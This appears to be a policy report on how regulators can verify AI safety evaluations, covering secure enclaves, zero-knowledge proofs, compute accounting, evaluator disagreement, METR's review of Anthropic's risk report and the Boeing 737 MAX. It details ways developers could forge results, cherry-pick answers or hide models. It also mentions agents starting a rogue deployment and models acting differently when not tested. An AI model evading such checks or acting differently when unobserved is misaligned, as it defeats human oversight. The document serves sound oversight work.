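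### Incidents as a track record

When a company has to correct accounts that its auditor approved, people ask what the auditor missed. Similarly, a regulator can keep every evaluation report and, whenever an incident occurs, look up the relevant ones to see whether the evaluator missed something.

A regulator can check an evaluator most easily if its reports contain predictions that can turn out wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten models a 10 percent chance that someone will publicly break its safeguards within six months, and this happens to four of them. If the evaluator's estimates were right and the cases were independent, the chance of four or more breaks would be only about 1 percent. An official can do this calculation without knowing anything about safeguards, but can't score a statement like "The safeguards appear robust."

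The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how hard it can be to compare an evaluator's warning with later events. Two months earlier, METR had warned in a report on four companies, including OpenAI, that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The attack broadly supports that concern, but OpenAI had started the agents behind it for a test, and METR had studied the models that existed in February and March. The attack therefore doesn't clearly show whether METR's prediction succeeded or failed.

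Incidents also provide slow and patchy evidence. Companies may not report the less serious ones, and a developer may fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. For the worst harms, a regulator can't wait for a track record.

### A safe way for staff to speak

An evaluator's employees know which findings their managers softened, and any one of them can tell an official exactly which file to open. Former PIP employees described the company's deception after the scandal, but they could have reported it years earlier.

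Suppose six people worked on an evaluation, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting that a finding was softened. The chance that at least one reports it is about 74 percent. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 3 percent, the combined chance falls to about 17 percent. That is below the 20 percent chance needed to deter shading in the earlier example, so protecting staff can matter as much as back-checking items.

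A useful channel for tips goes directly to the regulator, covers the evaluator's contractors and former employees, and overrides confidentiality agreements, since the evidence will often be a developer's secret. The developer's staff need the same protection because they may know that the evaluator received the wrong records. Some tips will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so the official should treat a tip as a reason to look at the papers, not as a finding.

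### Errors that every evaluator shares

These checks all work badly when the whole field makes the same mistake. If every evaluator uses a weak harness, a back-check will confirm the low score. The test plan will match the report, the working papers will be in order, and no employee will raise the problem because nobody will have noticed it. When three national institutes tested the same model, they caught a fault in Singapore's software because the other two teams had set up theirs differently. If all three had used the faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

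Adding evaluators helps much less than it seems to. Suppose each evaluator misses 40 percent of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, two evaluators both miss only 16 percent, and ten would almost never all miss the same one. Now suppose that 20 percent of dangerous models have a kind of danger that no evaluator knows how to find, and that each evaluator misses a quarter of the others. Each still misses 40 percent overall, but the results for a group are very different:

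| Evaluators | All miss the danger, independent errors | All miss the danger, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 2 | 16 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 | About 0.01 percent | 20 percent |

However many evaluators the regulator hires, they will miss at least a fifth of the dangerous models.

Planted flaws don't solve this either, because the people who plant them mostly come from the same field and plant the flaws they can imagine. A regulator can do a little better by asking the second evaluator to use a different method from the first, and by paying people outside the field, such as criminal investigators or working biologists, to run some tests. It could also reward anyone who breaks a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5, which none of the usual evaluators had reported publicly. But outsiders can generally test only released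 models, so a shared blind spot about internal models could last until something goes wrong.

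## Can cryptography and secure hardware replace trust in the evaluator?

Many of the checks described so far depend on records that someone could have altered. An institute that rescores a transcript must assume the transcript is genuine, and an official who reads a score must assume it came from the right model. Cryptography and specialised chips can replace some of these assumptions with evidence, and the two highest assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues depend on such tools. The tools have improved quickly in the past year, though none of the trials below involved a developer's most capable model.

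### Five separate claims

An official who asks whether an evaluation was genuine is asking several questions at once, and no single tool answers them all.

| Claim | Most useful tool | What the official still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This was the model tested | Cryptographic fingerprint, checked inside a secure enclave | That the developer named the right model |
| This was the test | Fingerprint of the test and its scoring software | That it was a good test |
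| These were the answers | Signed result, or zero-knowledge proof | The chip maker, or the proof software |
| Customers get the same model | Fingerprint check during use, or statistical signature | Any use that nobody checks |
| The developer has no other, hidden model | Accounting for computing power | Unlisted chips, and cheap changes to known models |

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing just one of the billions of numbers in a model's file gives a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, so a developer can publish a model's fingerprint without revealing the model.

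An evaluator can publish a fingerprint of its test in the same way, but it should mix random data into the file first. Otherwise a developer that suspects which questions are in the test could compute fingerprints of its guesses until one matched. The same method lets an evaluator register a test plan in advance and keep it secret until the testing is over.

### One evaluation, step by step

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show that anyone ran it. To show that, the evaluator can use a secure enclave. This is hardware that runs a program in isolation and keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a statement of which software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

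Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a whole evaluation like this. In slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model.
2. The evaluator agrees on the test with the regulator and publishes a fingerprint of the questions and scoring software.
3. Someone starts an enclave. The developer and the evaluator each check the chip's signed statement to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
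4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave computes both fingerprints, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the two fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
6. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones published at the start.

If the developer substituted a safer model, or the evaluator left out difficult questions, a fingerprint wouldn't match. The evaluator also couldn't raise the score afterwards to please the developer, because changing the statement would invalidate the signature.

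Someone could still run the test ten times and publish only the best result. The regulator can prevent this by issuing a random code for each approved run, which the enclave includes in the signed statement. If a code never comes back with a result, the regulator should ask what happened to that run.

### What the trials have shown

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. The trial used nothing secret. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's test. Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (*Enabling External Scrutiny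 of AI Systems* (2025) gives the time as under two hours, perhaps because it counts more of the preparation.)

Schnabl and colleagues measured costs on a more useful model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They compressed it to fit into an enclave on ordinary processors, where it produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, so the enclave itself about doubled the cost. An uncompressed version on a graphics chip without an enclave produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12. The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as this, and the slower processors account for the part of the difference that the enclave does not.

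Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside organisations had used such an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial fell short of this because neither side had anything confidential to protect.

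AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one of the two tests, using questions that no model had ever processed on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other. Leaks of test questions are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

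The Google pilot still required a good deal of trust. Each side is supposed to inspect the other's software, or at least see evidence that the hidden parts can perform only approved operations and can't send data out. Google's software for running Gemini contained too much proprietary code for this, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm that it matched the published version. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about which software was running.

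Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, which are understandable in a first attempt. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, since the enclave slows computing by less than 5 percent. That figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. The largest models also need many chips working together, which the pilot didn't attempt.

### When the developer owns the hardware

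An enclave normally protects a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company. The customer only has to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against them. In the Google pilot, the cloud company was also the developer.

Researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of enclave, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself. Schnabl and colleagues mention attacks that exploit information leaking from a running chip and attacks that misdirect a processor's memory accesses. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the protection NVIDIA claims for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

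A signed test result is weaker evidence than it appears when it comes from a machine in the developer's own building. A stranger in a distant data centre has little to gain from attacking the hardware, but a developer that owns it has physical access, skilled engineers, plenty of time and a product it wants to release. If the developer extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign a good result for a test that never took place, and the signature would still pass the regulator's check.

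The regulator could require a neutral company to host the enclave, or put its own sealed machine in the developer's building. A neutral host is safer for the regulator, but it could break into the enclave and steal the developer's model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining enclaves with physical safeguards and contracts, which seems wise whoever owns the machine.

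Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on several makers' chips. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of two brands, and the two chances are independent. A forger would have to break both, and the chance of that is 0.25 percent. But a thief who wanted the model or the questions would need to break only one, and the chance of that rises to almost 10 percent. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the regulator worries more about a false result or theft.

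### Proving the answers without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer, and the official wouldn't need to see the model or trust any hardware.

It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it, but a simpler trick shows how it can work. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table A times table B equals table C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

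A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, it will almost certainly fail the check, because the developer had to commit to C before knowing r. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about a trillion multiplications and the check takes about 300 million. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind for every step of the model's computation, and zero-knowledge systems also hide the tables.

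Zero-knowledge checks take little work for the checker but a lot for the developer. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than running the model. By November, two new systems were much faster. Anthropic built one, FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes Solberg's own system and compares it with FlashProve. The table uses Solberg's figures, except for FlashProve's slowdown, which comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher proposing an alternative.

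| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Slowdown | 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary service takes to read the text | 41 to 50 times the time to run the model |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a 1,024-token passage | A whole reply |
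| Size of a proof | About 18.8 megabytes | About 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the model | Yes | No; about 20,000 proofs would reveal it |

The two slowdowns are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is faster. FlashProve is more useful for a closed model, because a proof that gradually reveals the model is of no use to the developer. Sable suits openly available models, and Solberg intends it for auditors who can handle large proofs.

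Sable proves more about each reply, including that the model's random choices came from a source fixed beforehand. FlashProve has an optional mode that covers whole replies, but it doesn't check the random choices, so a developer could generate several answers and prove only the most harmless one. If a model gives a dangerous answer 30 percent of the time and the developer picks from five answers, the official will see a dangerous answer only about 0.2 percent of the time. FlashProve also accepts incomplete replies, so a developer could cut one off just before the dangerous part.

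Both systems prove the computations of a slightly altered model, which uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual kind because ordinary chips round numbers in ways that vary from run to run. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the original 6.8 percent of the time on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. For Sable, the figure was 13.7 percent. If each difference were independent, even a 6.8 percent rate would mean that a 50-token reply matched the original throughout only about 3 percent of the time.

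Most of these differences are probably harmless, such as the use of a synonym. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and maths tests. But Song objects that a proof about the altered model isn't a proof about the one customers use. He is right unless the developer also sells the altered version, or shows that the two behave alike on the dangers the regulator cares about.

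To prove a whole evaluation, the developer would have to prove every answer and the scoring. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, 500 short exchanges would cost about $32 and take one chip about 13 hours. UK AISI let a model use up to 100 million tokens on a single attempt at its simulated network attack. Proving 100 million tokens would cost about $1,600 and take one chip about 26 days. Proofs for a frontier model would cost far more than those for Sable's 32-billion-parameter model. The proof would cover only what the model wrote, not how the simulated network responded.

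For now, enclaves are more practical for long evaluations, and zero-knowledge proofs are better for a few important answers when officials don't trust the hardware. Officials should be careful with commercial claims. The start-up Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, according to noze, but outsiders can't rerun its benchmark.

### Whether customers get the tested model

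Schnabl and colleagues extend their design to cover the model that customers use. An enclave serving the model checks the model's fingerprint against the one in the public log and signs a statement linking each reply to the audited model. This would be excellent evidence that customers are getting the model that was audited, but a developer would have to serve every customer from enclaves and repeat the audit whenever it changed the model.

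A statistical signature requires much less computation. With *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, the provider records a compressed trace of the model's internal activity as it generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the same text through the evaluated model and compares the traces. In *TOPLOC*'s own tests, this always detected a changed model and never raised a false alarm. But the checker needs a copy of the model, which developers of closed models rarely share. The regulator could ask a neutral host to keep the evaluated model in an enclave and compare the traces there.

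An official with only a customer account can compare the deployed model's answers with those of the tested model. Suppose the tested model chose heads in 620 of 1,000 attempts when asked to name one side of a coin, and the deployed model chooses it in 500. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of two or three percentage points, so the models, or their settings, are probably different. But if the developer sends only 2 percent of customers to the second model and the rest to the tested one, the expected gap is about a quarter of a point, which is too small for the official to notice.

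Song proposes checking a random sample of the computation behind each reply. By default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The check would probably catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, since most of the computation would change. It is much less useful to a safety regulator, because removing a safeguard may change very little of the computation.

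### Looking for hidden models

A proof about one model can't show that the developer has no others. The best available way to check for them is compute accounting. The regulator adds up how much work the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the training and other uses that the developer has declared, and asks the developer to explain the rest. It can get the total from chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills.

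The accounts have to be very accurate. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If the declared work explains 95 percent of this, then the unexplained work is:

0.05 × 100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but not above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could also label secret training as failed experiments. To catch this, an inspector could pick a declared experiment at random, rerun a short stretch of it from a saved version of the model, and check whether the result matches the original.

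Chips could eventually keep some of these records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could verify claims about training, including that the developer ran particular automated evaluations at regular intervals. This would help a regulator worried about models that are dangerous long before release. But the devices are still only a proposal, and they would not cover chips that lack them.

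Compute accounting also can't find a hidden model that took little compute to make. A developer can retrain an existing model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. A whistleblower or an embedded evaluator is far more likely to find such a model than an auditor checking electricity use.

### A valid signature on a poor test

In the national institutes' joint exercise, an enclave would have signed both Singapore's faulty maths score and the corrected one. It would also have signed both the British and the American reading scores, and the signatures would not have shown an official which team's elicitation was adequate. A signature also cannot show that a model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

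Secrecy can make a poor test harder to notice. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only an overall score. The institutes needed the transcripts to find Singapore's error, and nobody can read them if the enclave erases them. The enclave should therefore send encrypted transcripts to the evaluator and the regulator, along with a signed fingerprint of the full set. In Google's pilot, by contrast, AVERI's staff received the model's answers and judged them themselves.

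Signed transcripts may be the most useful product of this technology, because they let another expert rescore the answers without wondering whether someone altered or removed any. An official still can't determine from them whether the evaluator was competent.

Enclaves suit fixed tests better than improvised ones. Someone trying to break a model's safeguards changes approach constantly, and in the 2024 trial both sides had to approve the code before it ran. If each new approach took 28 minutes to approve, a tester could try about 17 in an eight-hour day. The two sides could approve a flexible testing program once and let the tester type anything into it, but new tools for looking inside the model would still need approval. For that sort of work, the regulator still has to rely mainly on the tester's skill and honesty.

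### Who checks the proof?

The mechanical step of checking a proof can be easy. An ordinary computer takes about 19 seconds to verify one of Sable's 4,096-token proofs, and the official only has to read "valid" or "invalid". Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which lets people use encryption without understanding it.

The lock shows that a connection is private, but people can easily misread it as a sign that the shop at the other end is honest. It also works only because browser makers and security specialists maintain the system behind it. For AI evaluations, someone would similarly have to inspect the enclave's software, keep a list of chips with known flaws, confirm that each fingerprint belongs to the model the developer says it does, and look for bugs in the verification program. Anthropic's team proved the mathematics of FlashProve's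 protocol in Lean, a computer proof checker, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

A state agency without engineers would have to hire someone to examine the software, so it would still depend on experts. CAISI, UK AISI, a university or an accredited laboratory with no ties to the developer could do it. Their examination is easier to trust than one evaluator's report, because the same software can serve hundreds of evaluations and any number of people can check it.

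If the software is public and always builds into exactly the same program, outsiders can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. An agency could therefore pay two or three independent groups to rebuild the software before its first use and after every update, and accept no signed results until the programs' fingerprints match.

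## What should a regulator do when evaluators disagree or cannot tell?

Competent evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same genuine records, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. An official who receives conflicting reports first has to find out what the evaluators disagree about, because experts can settle only some kinds of disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

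Some disagreements are about facts. If one evaluator reports that a monitor covered all of a developer's agents and another reports that it covered 80 percent, at least one of them is wrong. An official can order a check of the traffic logs without knowing anything about AI.

Disagreements about method are harder. Two evaluators may accept every transcript but dispute whether cheating counts as failure, or whether a staff survey can show what a model cannot do. Experts should debate these questions, but they need the official to tell them what the result will be used for.

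Two evaluators can also agree on how risky a model is but disagree about whether it is safe enough. Suppose both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contributes to a disaster this year, but only one finds that risk tolerable. Whether the risk is tolerable is a political question, which legislators, or officials who answer to them, have to decide.

Finally, an evaluator may conclude that the evidence is too thin to tell. This finding should barely change an official's estimate of the danger, even though nobody found anything bad. If the official thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of danger, the estimate should stay at about 10 percent. In the earlier example, a clean report from even a mediocre test cut it to 4.5 percent.

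### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR's review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes all four. That part covers the risk that AI could automate research and so speed up progress in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low.

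Anthropic's tests no longer helped much in judging whether Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, slightly above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had chosen for ruling out such a match. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

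METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on material the public couldn't see. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages Anthropic had redacted and answers to more than two dozen questions.

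The lowest probability staff could choose on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same headline result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Five people had first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been forecasting something else, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

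METR had other doubts about the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher tier of safeguards, and one table of questions covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by 19 percent.

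METR had two objections to Anthropic's logic. It thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this. It also pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

| Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? | METR's view of the reasoning |
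|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields | Yes | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Yes | Significant issues |
| It would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Yes | Sufficient |

METR could accept the conclusion despite the weak argument because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. In a summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

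The developer and the evaluator reached the same conclusion, but the developer had not proved its case. The evaluator filled the gap with evidence from months of public use after Anthropic released the model, which a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would not have had. An official who read only the two conclusions would have missed this.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two final versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and one assuming corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was expected to state that one person hadn't answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the better tools. These corrections let METR drop one significant issue and one minor one. The factual error was easy to fix, but all the disputes about method remained.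 METR recommends that people read the original version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

METR had reached a similar verdict in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several subclaims weak. It also acknowledged that it was more confident because weeks of public use had brought no major incidents.

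In the spring, METR's objection about partial automation did not change its conclusion. By November, the objection had become the main issue because, The Indian Express reports, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress even though human researchers remained in control. An official who ignored the objection because both sides agreed on the rating would have missed the most useful part of the review.

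### Safety cases

A regulator can make objections like these easier to find by asking for a safety case, a written argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence and states every assumption on the way. Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to have one. In February, Anthropic's safety case might have listed these assumptions:

- AI research will be automated before other dangerous research.
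- Only full automation is dangerous.
- Staff can predict what the model could do with better tools.
- An answer of "unlikely" means that the chance is very small.

An official could challenge the last of these with simple arithmetic. Challenging the others takes an expert, but the official can at least ask for one on each.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety claims, with justifications that outside experts review. They name three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe: the evaluators thought of every way it could do harm, a model that fails their tests would also fail at the real task, and the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. Claims about future models rest on seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

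They think developers may be able to justify the first three when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators then only have to anticipate what people would try. A model acting on its own might find a route to harm that no human would think of, and they don't see how anyone could currently rule that out.

An argument that relies on many assumptions can be fairly weak even if each assumption is good. If three independent assumptions each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent, and with ten it falls to about 35 percent. If any assumption is false, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, although it may still be.

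Barnett and Thiergart would forbid further development when the assumptions behind an evaluation are inadequately justified. They also believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified today, so their rule would probably stop a lot of frontier development immediately. Legislators may want that, but they should understand this effect before voting for what looks like a documentation requirement. A milder rule would require the same list of assumptions and justifications but let the official decide how much each gap matters.

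Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had left many hazards unresolved, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. METR's argument from months of public use is better, because people would probably notice if a model automated a whole field of research. The same argument would be poor for a danger that stays hidden until it happens.

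### Experts in the same room

Australian judges often have to choose between experts on subjects the judges don't know well. A practical method they use is to have the experts meet before the hearing and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. The experts then give evidence together. The judge puts the same question to each of them, and they can also question one another.

This would suit AI evaluations. An official could ask each evaluator what result would change their mind, or what "very low" means as a number. The written statement has to come first, because otherwise the more confident speaker may win. Both evaluators also need to see the same evidence. An evaluator who has read only the redacted report can't contradict one who has seen the questionnaire, so the regulator must be able to override confidentiality agreements between developers and evaluators.

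Members of a standing panel, such as the EU's 60 experts, can read the objections to one report and ask what the developer did about them when the next one arrives. But officials don't have to follow a panel's advice. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked its outside advisers about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose two main trials had conflicting results. Ten of the 11 members voted against treating the favourable trial as the primary evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The next June, the agency approved the drug because it reduced plaques in the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients, and three advisers resigned.

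The vote was still useful because it was public. Doctors knew that the agency had overruled its advisers, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. If the advisers had met in private, the approval might have looked like expert consensus.

Published dissents serve the same purpose within a team. An evaluator whose staff split three to two may write one cautious paragraph that everyone can sign, and the regulator never learns that two people thought the model was dangerous. The regulator should ask the minority to write its own paragraph, ideally with a probability.

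### What to do when nobody knows

However well an official questions the experts, the answer will sometimes be that nobody knows, and the official has to decide anyway. The right decision depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *D* the loss from refusing it if it is safe. Refusing is the better choice when:

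p × H > (1 − p) × D, which means p > D ÷ (H + D)

Suppose refusing a safe model costs $2 billion in lost business and benefits to users. If approving a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, the official should refuse whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2 percent. If it would do $10 billion of harm, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier example, in which the chance of danger was 10 percent before any testing.

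| What the evaluator reports | Chance of danger | $100 billion at stake | $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous models | 0.6 percent | Approve | Approve |
| Clean, from a test that catches 60 percent | 4.5 percent | Refuse | Approve |
| Can't tell | 10 percent | Refuse | Approve |

The numbers are made up, and real ones would be much vaguer. But two officials with the same report could properly make opposite decisions, and further argument between evaluators about the test wouldn't change that. The calculation also leaves out who is harmed by each mistake. The developer suffers much of the loss from a wrong refusal, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the developer will prefer a higher limit than the public would.

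#### Burden of proof

Legislators usually specify who has to prove what, and rarely set a probability. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. California's November report would let officials shut down a model only on compelling evidence, so inconclusive evidence would leave the model available. If a regulator had had to decide on Anthropic's February report alone, METR's doubts would have meant refusal under the drug standard and approval under the California one.

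The rule for inconclusive results also affects how much evidence the regulator gets. If a model is approved automatically unless an evaluator finds a problem in time, the developer gains from handing it over late and answering questions slowly. If an inconclusive result means refusal instead, the developer has a strong reason to give the evaluator more time.

But a regulator that may refuse approval whenever it is unsure can remain unsure for years. People blame officials for disasters but seldom for useful products that never appeared. A law can limit such delays by setting a deadline and requiring the regulator to state what further evidence would settle the matter.

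A regulator could reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer before it releases a model whose predecessor came close to a danger threshold, and on the state when it wants to withdraw a model that millions of people already use. There should be an exception for emergencies in which waiting for proof could make the harm irreversible.

#### Conditions and expiry dates

The official can also approve a model with conditions. For example, the developer might have to release it only to a few hundred known customers, disable its ability to run code, and finish a particular test within 60 days. The limited release produces some of the evidence from real use that METR relied on, while exposing far fewer people to the model.

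Conditional approval works only if the regulator can enforce the conditions and withdraw the approval. The Food and Drug Administration gave aducanumab's maker, Biogen, until 2030 to finish a trial testing whether the drug helped patients. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before finishing the trial. Conditional approval also makes little sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

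Every approval should lapse when the model changes. Anthropic's February argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. UK AISI tested the more capable Mythos Preview in April, so when METR published its review of the argument on 8 May, the agreement between Anthropic and METR already left out Anthropic's most capable model. METR's November review likewise covered only the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

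The law therefore has to define which changes end an approval. An approval could expire after six months, or sooner if the developer starts using a model that scores well above the approved one, even internally. Someone must also be required to start the new review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote.

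Ratings also need fixed meanings so that officials can tell whether a risk has grown. In February, Anthropic's headline rating for automated research was "very low", but its text also called the risk "low". In August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating "stays at" low, with noticeably less conviction. It is therefore unclear whether the risk rose by one step or stayed the same.

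### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can happen when a regulator can't follow the argument. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to an aircraft manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation later found that key FAA certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, didn't know about the change. They had effectively approved an earlier version.

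On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way and killed 157 people.

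Regulators then disagreed about the burden of proof. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane, and waited until 13 March, when new data suggested a link between the crashes. It did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020.

An international team of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had too little involvement with MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of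 the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

The official reviewers disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the transport secretary defended it in January 2020 and suggested improvements, while the House committee thought the FAA had delegated far too much. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December. The FAA now has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can't delegate key safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

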